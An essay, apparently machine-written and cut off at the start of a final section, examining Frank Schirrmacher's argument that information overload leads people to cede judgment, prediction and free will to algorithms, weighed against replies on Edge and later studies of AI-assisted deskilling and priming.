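# Frank Schirrmacher's warnings about handing human judgment to algorithms

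## Who Schirrmacher was and how he came to write about machines

Frank Schirrmacher (1959–2014) was a German journalist and author who argued from 2009 until his death that people were handing their judgment over to software. He believed that programs that select information and forecast behaviour were taking over decisions people had previously made for themselves, including decisions about what is important. In *The Age of the Informavore*, Schirrmacher (2009) said that for centuries people's own brains had decided what mattered to them, but "now, apparently, it will be decided somewhere else."

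Schirrmacher was a journalist, not a computer scientist. He studied German, English and philosophy, wrote a doctorate on Kafka, and spent his working life at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily with a conservative reputation. According to Albrecht von Lucke's *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2014), he became an editor in the culture section in 1985, its head in 1989, before he was thirty, and one of the paper's *Herausgeber* in 1994. The FAZ had five *Herausgeber*, and the usual translation, "co-publisher", understates the role. Edge's *Frank Schirrmacher 1959-2014* (2014) describes it as a mixture of section head, co-editor-in-chief and chief executive. He was responsible for the culture and science pages and could fill them more or less as he liked.

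### A newspaper that could start a debate

Germans call those culture pages the feuilleton. They carry many book and theatre reviews, but also long arguments about public questions. Standpoint's *Kultur Shock* gives the examples of assisted suicide and immigration policy, which a British or American reader would look for on the opinion pages. Academics write for the feuilleton and answer one another in it. The best-known case began in the FAZ in June 1986, when the historian Ernst Nolte published an article questioning whether the Holocaust was historically unique. Habermas (1986) attacked him the following month in *A Kind of Settlement of Damages*, and the quarrel occupied the country's historians well into 1987. Peacock's *Philosophical Rumblings in the German Republic* places a later row over philosophy and genetic engineering in the same tradition.

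In 1986 professors started the arguments and newspapers gave them space. Von Lucke argues that Schirrmacher reversed the order by starting debates from inside the paper, out of nothing if necessary, and then recruiting the experts. The tabloid Bild and the weekly Der Spiegel printed extracts from his books before publication, and von Lucke, who disliked the arrangement, thinks this made the books bestsellers. *Das Methusalem-Komplott* (2004), his warning about an ageing society, sold more than a million copies in Germany. When Schirrmacher turned to computers in 2009, he had an audience that no German specialist in the subject could have reached, and a record of raising alarms that made some readers wary in advance.

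### The manifesto of 2000

By then he had been interested in technology for almost ten years, at first as an enthusiast. In April 2000 he published *Die Patente der Fliege*, an account of meeting Craig Venter, whose company was racing to decode the human genome. Around the same time the media owner Hubert Burda introduced him to John Brockman, a New York literary agent who runs the online magazine Edge. Brockman's slogan, the "third culture", referred to scientists who take the large questions about human life directly to the public instead of leaving that to literary intellectuals.

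Their telephone calls led to a manifesto, *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech*, which the FAZ printed on 23 May 2000. In it, Schirrmacher (2000) mocked European intellectuals for fumbling with new word-processing software while people elsewhere programmed the future. He complained that hardly anyone in Germany knew of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who was predicting that computers would exceed the human brain within a lifetime. Kurzweil might be wrong, he wrote, but was worth talking about. He argued that Europe had so far supplied melancholy and the "software of ego crisis" when it ought to be "helping write the code for tomorrow." He promised a series of articles by the people who were writing that code.

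The series followed within weeks. Kurzweil and David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, both appeared in it, and Gelernter's manifesto on the future of computing came out in the FAZ and on Edge at the same time. The piece that caused most argument was a warning by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He had published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the American magazine Wired that spring, and the FAZ ran a slightly shortened translation on 6 June. According to Brödner (2001), in *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens*, Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), and above all machines that could copy themselves, multiply out of control and displace human beings. He thought there would not be time to develop a defence, and that a defence might be as dangerous as the technology itself. The only realistic course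 he saw was to give up the most dangerous technologies and accept limits on the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

On 27 June 2000, in a stunt that people still remember, the first six pages of the feuilleton contained only the letters of the last stretch of the genome sequence from Venter's company. In *Avantgarde spielen*, published in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Hermes (2000) mocked it as a kind of sound poem delivered with great self-importance.

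Brödner, who worked at a research institute on labour and technology, was angrier. He welcomed the culture pages' new openness to technology, but objected that Germany's leading culture section had given Kurzweil and Joy so much room and printed no adequate rebuttal, although critics of artificial intelligence had been making detailed arguments for decades. He thought the paper was aiming for effect. Some of his doubts have dated badly, since he listed a telephone that interprets between languages among Kurzweil's unproven assertions, and such telephones now exist. But his complaint about method does not depend on who was right about the machines, and reviewers made it again in 2009.

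Schirrmacher also met resistance inside the FAZ. Von Lucke counts eleven editors, several of them prominent, who left in two waves after disputes with him over the direction of the feuilleton. The critic Alan Posener thought the pressure had changed Schirrmacher's argument for putting science in the culture pages. In a piece for Die Welt that November, which Edge republished as *How the slogan "The Third Culture" has become a runaway success* (2000), Posener wrote that Schirrmacher had at first argued that science raised exciting questions. After criticism from colleagues, he argued instead that technology was dangerous and that somebody had to make it intelligible to society.

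In 2000 Schirrmacher printed Joy's alarm two weeks after his own call to arms, so it is too simple to say that he was an optimist then and had become a pessimist by 2009. In both texts, he seems to have been interested in the people who build machines and in their ideas. *Beyond 2001* (Schirrmacher, 2000) shows this best. He had gone to a nanotechnology company near Dallas to meet Robert Freitas, who had written a technical reply to Joy. He left the feasibility of tiny robots to better-informed colleagues and wanted to know what it meant that these engineers had grown up on *Star Trek* and on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He argued that German critics had spent decades studying how images and models gain power over reality, and were now answering a current example with ridicule.

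### The quarrel over free will

After the attacks of September 2001, Schirrmacher moved on to other subjects, but his feuilleton continued to cover the natural sciences. A few years later it became a main venue for the dispute over whether brain research had refuted free will, a dispute he would connect with software.

Much of the argument went back to an experiment by the American physiologist Benjamin Libet in the early 1980s. Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot circling a clock face when they first felt the urge. Meanwhile he recorded the slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain that precedes such movements. The build-up began roughly half a second before the wrist moved, but the volunteers reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before. The brain seemed to have started on the movement before the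 person was aware of the urge to move.

Two German neuroscientists, Wolf Singer in Frankfurt and Gerhard Roth in Bremen, concluded from such findings and other brain research that nobody could have acted otherwise than they did, because decisions are brain processes and brain processes have prior causes. Both saw consequences for criminal law, which blames offenders on the assumption that they could have acted differently. Singer made this argument in the FAZ in January 2004, under a headline meaning that no one can be other than he is. Philosophers, lawyers and other brain researchers replied in the same pages, and Christian Geyer, an editor in Schirrmacher's section, collected many of the contributions in a paperback that year.

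Philosophers usually replied that Singer had refuted a kind of freedom nobody needs. In their view, people act freely when they weigh their own reasons and act on them, and the weighing is still theirs even though neurons carry it out. Others doubted that flexing a wrist for no reason tells us much about choosing a career or committing a crime. Libet did not draw the strong conclusion either, because he thought the last fifth of a second left time for a conscious veto. In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and two colleagues weakened the experiment further by showing that random fluctuations in brain activity, averaged backwards from the moment of movement, produce much the same curve without an early decision.

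Schirrmacher connected the denial of free will to computers in 2009, when he said in the Edge talk that it was "a very big issue here in Germany" and would grow bigger once software could forecast what people were going to do.

### The talk and the two books

Schirrmacher returned to the subject of machines partly because of the financial crisis. George Dyson, a historian of computing, recalled in a tribute collected by Edge that Schirrmacher wrote to him in 2009 to ask whether the crisis wasn't the first event in which the machines had taken over. Schirrmacher had just had lunch with "the German secretary of Treasury", as he put it in English, and had heard about five days when nobody could explain what was happening. That July he wrote to Brockman from Vietnam with questions for Dyson and for Larry Page, one of Google's founders. After dozens of emails, Brockman visited him in Frankfurt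 and recorded a conversation.

Edge published Schirrmacher's talk on the "informavore" on 27 October 2009. An informavore is a creature that consumes information as others consume food, and Schirrmacher used the word as a metaphor for people online. He spoke in English, his second language, and Brockman printed the result nearly verbatim, so it would be unfair to read much into a single phrase. Sixteen people replied, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Gerd Gigerenzer and Steven Pinker, writers about the internet such as Nicholas Carr and Evgeny Morozov, and Brockman himself.

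Schirrmacher (2009) presented his considered argument in *Payback*, published that November. The first chapter contains more careful versions of some of the talk's central passages. The print files are dated 12 October, so the replies on Edge came too late to change the book. In the first part, a diagnosis of about 150 pages, Schirrmacher asks why we do what we do not want to do, and blames an overload of information that leaves people unable to tell what matters. In the second, a remedy of about 65 pages, he asks how we can regain control over our thinking. In *Ego: Das Spiel des Lebens* ("the game of life"), published in 2013, he extended the argument from the individual mind to the economy.

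He insisted in the talk that he was not speaking of "cultural pessimism". That is a serious charge in German because it recalls the early twentieth-century conservatives who saw the decline of the West in technology. *Payback* opens with a similar defence. Schirrmacher tells the reader that he got a toy computer for his confirmation, that he has never felt defeated by a device, and that he is neither a hermit nor an Amish man of the internet age, but that his head can no longer keep up. This is believable as an account of his habits, but his prose swings between extremes: within two pages he predicts that people will submit to the "authoritarian rule" of machines in almost every area of life, and then finds an enormous opportunity in the same technology.

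### What the software of 2009 did

Strictly, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as long division. In the German debate, the word came to refer loosely to any large software system that ranks, recommends or decides. Schirrmacher's examples were Google's search, Amazon's suggestions and Genius, a function of Apple's music program.

A search engine has to put millions of matching pages in some order. Google's founders had published their basic idea, PageRank, in 1998: a link from one page to another counts as a vote, and votes from important pages count for more. The score of a page *p* is

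PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and L(q) is the number of links on *q*. A page thus divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. The factor d, usually 0.85, stands for a reader who mostly follows links but now and then jumps to a page at random. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal values and repeats the sum until they settle. By 2009 this was one ingredient among some two hundred, and the full recipe was secret, which Schirrmacher counted among the obstacles to understanding Google at all. That December, a few weeks after *Payback* appeared, Google also began to adjust results to the past searches of people who had no account with it.

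Recommendation programs compared customers' behaviour, which required no understanding of the books or songs themselves. Amazon's program searched old orders for items that the same people tended to buy, correcting for bestsellers because so many customers buy them. Someone who looked at one book then saw others that the same customers had often bought. Genius compared a user's music library with those of other users and built playlists from songs that often occurred together.

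Profiling used the same kind of record to draw conclusions about the person. Websites placed a small file called a cookie in a visitor's browser, and an advertising company whose advertisements appeared on thousands of sites could recognise that browser on each of them. The company inferred an age group or an interest in cars from the pages visited, and chose advertisements to match. Shops collected comparable records through loyalty cards, and one of the largest German schemes shared the name of Schirrmacher's book, Payback. The result was an estimate that people with a certain history clicked on a certain advertisement somewhat more often than others did. The estimate could be wrong about any particular person and still be profitable, because advertisers bought their audiences by the thousand.

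## How overload hands judgment to software

The first argument of *Payback* begins with a complaint about email and ends with a prediction about who will be in charge. Schirrmacher never set it out in steps, but the opening chapter and the Edge talk contain five of them, and they are easier to judge separately:

1. Information feeds on attention, and attention is scarce.
2. Overloaded people can no longer sort the important from the unimportant.
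3. They therefore rely on systems that select for them.
4. They lose the rules of thumb they no longer use, and so rely on the systems even more.
5. Thinking moves out of the head onto digital platforms, and people submit to the authority of machines.

The claim about lost rules of thumb matters most. Letting software sort the news is merely a convenience as long as people can go back to sorting it themselves, but they cannot do that if they lose the skill in the meantime.

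### Attention as food

The psychologist George Miller coined the word "informavore" in the early 1980s, though Schirrmacher credited it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others. *Payback* reverses the image of people consuming information and describes information as feeding on human attention. Schirrmacher then borrowed Darwin's reasoning, taken from Malthus, that when a population outgrows its food supply, some of its members die out. He argued that there are now more ideas than brains to hold them, so ideas compete for survival inside people's heads. He thought this competition had already hit publishers, television and the music industry, and would soon reach each person's memory, career and friendships.

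The economist Herbert Simon made this point in 1971 without the comparison to animals. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information means a shortage of attention. This is hard to dispute, but how far the shortage has grown is much less certain. Schirrmacher cites an estimate from Berkeley that the world stored five exabytes (five billion gigabytes) of new information in 2003, but stored data takes up no attention until somebody looks at it. In the 2009 edition, he wrote that one person must have produced and sent each piece of information, and another must have read and stored it. He removed the sending and the reading in the 2011 paperback. The correction is right, but without the claim that somebody read each piece, the figure no longer shows how much attention the information used.

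Two of the people who replied to Schirrmacher on Edge doubted that the shortage was new. Annalena McAfee, a writer and former editor of the Guardian's literary supplement, said that anyone with access to a library had always faced more than a brain could handle. John Bargh, a social psychologist at Yale, added that the brain throws away most of what the senses deliver within half a second, and copes. But Bargh made an exception for conscious multitasking, such as telephoning while driving, which people do badly, and the next step in Schirrmacher's argument depends on that exception.

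### Digital Taylorism

At the beginning of the twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Taylor timed factory workers with a stopwatch, broke each job into its smallest movements and prescribed the most efficient way to do them. "Digital Taylorism" is the same treatment applied to the mind. Peters (2013), in *Against the Tide*, a collection of portraits of critics of digitalisation, reports that Schirrmacher took the phrase from the American writer Maggie Jackson.

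In the talk, Schirrmacher drew a parallel with the late nineteenth century, when scientists in Germany and Austria studied the body as a "human motor" and counted calories to get more work out of it. Workers then had to adapt their muscles to the new machines, he argued, and people now have to adapt their brains to computers by multitasking. He saw an important difference in that factory workers could call the work exhausting and inhuman and blame the factory, while people who cannot keep up with their messages blame themselves for being bad at multitasking. This observation would hold even if computers had no lasting effect on the brain.

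*Payback* also contains a much stronger claim, that the information explosion is physically changing the brain the way industrial work changed the body. All learning physically changes the brain, so the claim is trivial unless Schirrmacher can show a particular harm. McAfee asked for evidence of that kind: a rise in attention disorders traceable to computer use, studies of memory loss among the young, or brain scans comparing people who multitask with those who do not.

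Schirrmacher did cite one study, in which Clifford Nass and two colleagues at Stanford compared students who habitually used several media at once with students who rarely did. The study, published in 2009, found that the heavy multitaskers were worse at ignoring irrelevant material. According to Peters, Schirrmacher called it "sensational" and took it to show that multitaskers cannot tell what is important. That conclusion goes too far, because ignoring a distracting shape on a screen is a different ability from knowing which news matters. The comparison also doesn't establish that multitasking makes people distractible, since distractible people may simply multitask more. In 2017 the psychologists Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein repeated the tests and got weaker results. When they corrected the published findings for the bias that small studies introduce, the link between multitasking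 and distractibility was no longer statistically significant.

Steven Pinker attacked the assumption of decline in the words "no longer". He proposed judging old media as strictly as new ones by imagining a switch back to them. If someone replaced Wikipedia with a shelf of expensive volumes that covered only academic topics, could be searched only by title and were never updated, nobody would expect people to become cleverer. Pinker had also noticed that diners who look up facts on their phones find out how often they are wrong. He did not count Schirrmacher among the technophobes, but his test is a problem for Schirrmacher's argument, because it is far from clear that people used to sort information well. They mostly left that to editors, including Schirrmacher. Schirrmacher could have answered that a phone can show who starred in a film but not whether the question was worth asking. That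 is true, but he had no measure of how well people judged importance before, so his claim of decline remains unproven.

### What is new about relying on a search engine

The talk contains a fairly good reason for relying on software to select what people see. Schirrmacher said that a student somewhere may have better ideas than any thinker we know. In the nineteenth century nobody would have found out. Today the student's thoughts could be online, along with everybody else's, and people will depend on systems that calculate which ones to show them. On this account, people let software select for them because they gain something by it, which makes the dependence reasonable and harder to give up.

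David Gelernter dismissed all of this. When Schirrmacher said that people suddenly depended on gadgets to remember things, Gelernter replied that this described the invention of writing. He listed phone books, paper calendars and clay tablets, and asked when people had ever not been forgetful. His reply fully answers the complaint about memory.

It works less well against the complaint about selection. A calendar gives back what its owner wrote in it, but a search engine puts pages in an order that the user did not choose and cannot check. Douglas Rushkoff, a media critic who also replied to the talk, pointed out that people with a calculator at least know what they are asking the machine to do. Newspapers select too, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large because newspaper readers can find out who the editors are and what they think.

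Information also flows from people to software. Schirrmacher wrote that no text message, search or click is lost, and that people are feeding the growth of a huge "synthetic brain" with their thoughts, words and emails. He insisted that this was a description and that he was not humanising a technical process. In 2009 it was an exaggeration, since companies used the records mainly to rank pages, recommend products and place advertisements. The image has held up better than most of the book, because developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of text that people had put online for other reasons.

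He also described a contest between people and computers, which had begun to pool their intelligence around the world. People, he said, would be hopelessly inferior for as long as they let the machines drive them. In his introduction to the talk, Brockman mentions Schirrmacher's interest in a question from George Dyson: "What if the price of machines that think is people who don't?" Machines could become better at thinking while people went on thinking as much as before. The loss Dyson describes occurs only if people stop doing something because a machine now does it for them. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, rejected the idea of a contest. He argued that the internet contains only the information that people have put into it, and that this information means nothing until a person understands it. He asked Schirrmacher to drop the tone of inevitability.

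### Losing the rules of thumb

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, ignores most of the available information and still produces a good enough decision. Gerd Gigerenzer, who directed a research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argued that such rules often serve people well. Schirrmacher relied on him heavily. He feared an "amputation of heuristics," in which people who had already lost some rules of calculation to the calculator would lose many more rules to Google and similar systems.

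Gigerenzer's reply was less gloomy. He mentioned a bank employee who could not work out 20 per cent of 500 euros without a calculator, but he presented this as the sort of story a technophobe would tell. He thought people and tools adapt to each other, with both losses and gains. Writing made a trained memory less important, and schools largely stopped teaching the art of memorising, but it also let people compare texts and do arithmetic that nobody could do in their head. Daniel Kahneman saw something similar in his grandchildren, who read much less than he had but were far better at searching, though he admitted that they were too small a sample. If Gigerenzer is right, losing a rule of thumb need not make people more dependent on software, provided they learn a new skill that still helps when the software is wrong or missing.

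In 2009 this was largely a matter of opinion. Since then psychologists have collected much evidence on cognitive offloading, letting a tool remember, calculate or judge in one's place. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) warn that people do worse when they lose a useful tool, and that this alone does not show the tool has damaged them. The useful comparison is with similar people who never had the tool.

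Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems without help. The second experiment added an ability test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension instead. A few months later, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 people in Britain, 283 of whom are relevant to this comparison. Their assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the full answer, and they told participants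 beforehand that a test without help would follow.

| Experiment | Task | People compared | Correct alone, after practice with AI | Correct alone, after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second | Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third | Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |
| Maier and colleagues | Fractions | 283 | 62% | 65% (not significant) |

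The first row probably overstates the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could qualify by copying. The second experiment fixed this flaw, and the gap shrank to six points. People who had used the AI also gave up on more problems afterwards, although in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

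How people used the assistant seems to matter more than whether they had one. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. Maier and colleagues also found that participants who asked for more complete answers did worse on the test. Fewer than 40 per cent of those given the plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, which may be why access alone did no detectable harm. People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so those who sought answers may have differed from the others to begin with. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, draws the same distinction between help that preserves the mental work needed for learning and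 help that displaces it.

These experiments support a weaker claim than Schirrmacher's. They lasted about fifteen minutes, with a test immediately afterwards, and mostly show people missing out on practice. He predicted that people would lose skills they already had. The closest evidence for that comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that experienced doctors found fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, when they worked without AI after months of working with it. Their study was observational, so something else may have changed over those months. Still, it concerns experts and an important skill, and the result is what one would expect if Schirrmacher was right.

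### Does anyone submit?

The last step combines the claim that thinking leaves the head, which Schirrmacher says it does "literally", with the claim that people submit to the machine. Gelernter objected to the first that nothing unconscious counts as thinking. A thunderstorm is complex and highly organised, he argued, but nobody concludes that the atmosphere is thinking. Whether or not he is right, the second claim needs its own evidence, because someone who does long division on paper does part of the work outside the head without submitting to it. Fraction tests cannot supply that evidence, because they measure what people can do alone, not whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

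Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came closer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let people decline to answer. They chose the questions and an AI model so that the advice would nearly always be wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In another, people with access to AI were right on 10 per cent of the questions, compared with 28 per cent for those without, yet their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6. When the advice appeared without being requested, as it does above many search results, people almost stopped declining.

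The experiment does not show that people had lost the ability to judge, even though they appeared to submit to an AI they were free to ignore. Nobody tested them again without the AI, and money changed their behaviour. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten for a wrong one and reminded people of this before every question, participants consulted the AI less often and were right more often. They also declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, though people without AI declined 41 per cent of the time under the same rules. People seem to have kept some capacity for doubt but mostly did not use it when they could get an answer from the AI. The researchers had also picked trivial questions to make the AI fail, and it is often sensible to trust an assistant that is usually right.

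Schirrmacher later described how people can come to defer to computers without losing any skill. In the preface to the 2011 paperback, he calls it a fantasy that computers will control people of their own accord, and says that the people, organisations and states that program them are the ones who can. He accepts that a bank employee may use software to assess a borrower, but strongly objects to treating the result as the last word. He adds that doctors, investment bankers and even tax offices are already at a legal disadvantage if someone can prove that they decided against the computer's recommendation. A doctor may therefore judge well and still follow the computer because overruling it is risky. This argument is better than the one about thinking leaving the head, and easier to act on, since legislators can change the rules on liability.

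### Creativity, tolerance and presence of mind

Schirrmacher's remedy in *Payback* follows from his view that people are in a contest with machines. Because machines will always be more perfect, he argues, people should allow themselves to be less perfect and strengthen the qualities he thought computers lacked and would have to envy: creativity, tolerance and presence of mind. The second half of the book, as Peters summarises it, advises readers to train their self-control, slow down, put up with uncertainty and practise seeing things from several perspectives. Much of this advice comes from the Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindfulness.

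Creativity no longer belongs on a list of things computers lack. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", noted that the example is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A mathematician who had found either result would have been called creative without hesitation, although one can define creativity so that neither counts.

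So the advice to specialise in whatever machines cannot do has failed for the first item on the list, and it would be rash to assume that the other two are safe. But the remedy had a second justification, which does not depend on people being better than machines. Schirrmacher approved of some countries letting pupils use the internet in their school-leaving exams, because nobody needs to memorise the length of the Nile any more. He wrote that what counts is whether the person looking something up knows which information is important and which is true. People need that ability to use a machine's answer at all, however good the machine is, and the film questions show what happens when they do not exercise it.

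There is some evidence that the advice about self-control can work, at least on a small scale. After each problem, Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short note, written by a language model, describing how much of the work they had just handed to the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. These participants asked for complete answers less often and did somewhat better on the test, although the statistical evidence for the improvement is weak. Offering more points for working independently had no such effect.

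## Prediction, steering and free will

Someone who has kept every skill can still be predictable, and Schirrmacher expected predictability to become the larger worry. In the Edge talk, Schirrmacher called prediction "the issue of the future" and expected it to change how people think about free will. He ran three claims together:

- **Prediction:** software can correctly forecast what a person will choose or like.
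- **Steering:** software can change what that person does.
- **Self-perception:** people who come to see themselves as predictable stop treating their choices as their own.

None of these implies the others. A pollster can forecast an election without changing anyone's vote, and an advertiser can increase sales without knowing who will buy.

### Tonight's concert

Schirrmacher said that children who grow up with programs like Genius will live with software that predicts more and more. As an example, he said it would predict the quality of a concert he was going to that evening. "Google will know it beforehand," he said, because the company can see what people are saying about the concert.

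Taken literally, this is a modest claim. It concerns the general verdict on a concert, and a critic who had heard the same programme the week before could make the same forecast. The film-maker Jesse Dylan, in his reply to Schirrmacher, extended it to the much more ambitious claim that Google would know whether you were enjoying a Neil Young concert before you did. Neither forecast affects a listener who never sees it. If he sees an unfavourable forecast and stays at home, the software has steered him, and nobody will find out whether he would have enjoyed the evening. He might also go, remember the forecast, and enjoy the music less.

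Displaying a prediction can partly produce the opinion it predicts. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film website to re-rate some films they had already rated. This time the site displayed a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes falsified by a full star. People's ratings moved towards the displayed prediction.

It is easy to mistake this for accuracy. Suppose, in an invented example, that a film service guesses what each of 2,000 customers will watch tonight. It picks 1,000 of them at random and puts its guess at the top of their screens. For the other 1,000 it records the guess but doesn't show it. In the first group 900 people watch the film it guessed, so the service can boast that it is right 90 per cent of the time. To learn whether it steered anyone, it has to look at the second group:

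steering effect = share who choose the film when shown the guess − share who choose it when not shown

If 900 people in the second group also watched the film, the effect is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and on balance the recommendation changed nothing. If only 600 did, the effect is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the recommendation added 300 viewers. The prediction is 90 per cent accurate in both cases. A service that predicts poorly can still have a large influence on what people watch. If 5 per cent of people watch a film when the service recommends it and 1 per cent watch it otherwise, the service's prediction is wrong 95 times out of 100, but its recommendation multiplies the audience by five.

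Companies can run this comparison at any time, but outsiders usually see only the first group, as Schirrmacher did. Genius's good guesses impressed him, but they are evidence only of prediction.

### Is it a loss to be predictable?

In her reply to Schirrmacher, Annalena McAfee said she would happily trade her free will for good recommendations. She pointed out that her birthplace, her parents' religion and her genes had already compromised it. Friends and booksellers had made insulting mistakes about her taste, whereas the programs got it right 90 per cent of the time (an offhand figure). If the programs only predict what she would have chosen anyway, they are a convenience and she gives up nothing. If they steer her, she can't know what she has lost, because she never sees what she would have picked without them. The bookseller also had a motive to steer her, with stock to sell, but she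 could allow for that.

Steven Pinker denied that free will was at stake. In his reply to Schirrmacher, he wrote that people can believe in free will as a "goal-directed, intermittently unified, knowledge-sensitive decision-making system" without believing in an immaterial soul. People with such a system can be very predictable. Because a vegetarian's reasons are stable, her friends know what she won't order in a steakhouse. The better her choices express her values, the easier they are to predict. This seems to me a complete answer on prediction, and most philosophers gave the same one in the German quarrel over brain research. But it leaves open whether steering threatens free will. If someone gives the vegetarian new information about farming and she changes her mind, the system Pinker describes has worked as it should. An influence that works only as long as she doesn't notice it would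 bypass that system.

Jaron Lanier's plea to drop the tone of inevitability concerned how people see themselves. He wrote that the ideas Schirrmacher had collected deny free will to people and then grant it to the internet. He expected most people to reject a modern world whose message was that computers exist and people don't, and feared that religious fanatics would benefit. Lanier thus agreed with Schirrmacher that the idea was harmful, but thought Schirrmacher was helping to spread it.

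Of Schirrmacher's claims, the one about self-perception has the least evidence so far. Daniel Kahneman noted that Schirrmacher thought losing the notion of free will might be dangerous, especially in Germany, though Kahneman admitted he had only a vague sense of what Schirrmacher meant. Psychologists had just begun to test a similar idea. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more on a test after reading a passage that called free will an illusion. Later attempts to repeat this mostly failed. Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, then pooled 145 experiments of this kind. The passages weakened people's belief in free will a little, but after allowing for small samples and unpublished failures, the researchers found little sign that behaviour changed. No experiment has tested the effect of living for years among programs that guess what you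 want, which is very different from reading one page.

### Bargh's catalogue of cues

Schirrmacher had named the psychologist John Bargh as claiming that there is no free will. Bargh replied with a more careful claim, that conscious will is not the only source of choices and impulses because the surroundings produce many of them directly. But he shared Schirrmacher's worry about steering and made it more specific.

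Bargh's field was priming, the claimed effect of unnoticed cues on later thought and behaviour. He said psychologists were quickly building a catalogue of rules of the form "if people meet cue X, they do Y". He feared an artificial agent that could search the whole catalogue instantly and use it to make a particular person think, feel or act as the agent's owner wished. Advertisers already did this crudely, he said, citing his own finding that television advertisements for snacks made both children and adults eat nearly 50 per cent more. In 2016 Emma Boyland and colleagues pooled the experiments on food advertising and found that it made children eat more, but found no effect on adults.

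The rest of the catalogue has held up much worse. In Bargh's most famous experiment, published with two colleagues in 1996, students rearranged jumbled sentences. Those whose sentences contained words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", then walked more slowly down the corridor. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. People did slow down when the experimenters expected them to, which suggests that the cue had come from the experimenters.

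A larger failure to replicate followed in 2018. Twenty years earlier, two Dutch psychologists had reported that people who spent a few minutes imagining a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on a general knowledge quiz than people who imagined a football hooligan. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues coordinated a repetition. In their main analysis of 4,493 people in 23 laboratories, they found a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

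Kahneman's change of mind suggests how much credibility priming research lost. In his reply to Schirrmacher he had written that "we are bathing in primes", and in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he told readers that disbelief in priming results was not an option. In 2017 he conceded that he had placed too much faith in studies with too few participants. Bargh had praised priming experiments for being so cheap and easy that even untrained undergraduates could run them. That now looks like part of the problem, since many small studies produce many chance results, and journals tend to publish the striking ones.

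Some priming effects are real. People recognise the word "nurse" a little faster after seeing "doctor", for example. But there is no good evidence for a large stock of hidden cues that reliably change what people do, and without one, the agent Bargh feared would have little to search. This weakens Bargh's version of the claim about steering and removes one of Schirrmacher's reasons for thinking that science had ruled out free will. It does not affect the claim about prediction, because Amazon's program compares orders and does not rely on a theory of the unconscious.

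Steering does not need hidden cues either. A company with millions of users can show two versions of a page and keep whichever works better, without knowing why it works. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with the faces of friends who had said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues compared voting records and found that these users were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than a group that saw no reminder. The effect on any one person was tiny, but it adds up to a lot of votes across 60 million people.

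### The argument of *Ego*

Four years after the talk, Schirrmacher gave a different account of how people are steered, one that doesn't depend on Bargh's work. In *Ego*, Schirrmacher (2013) describes "information capitalism", an economy in which machines record, predict and price human behaviour, and traces it back to the Cold War.

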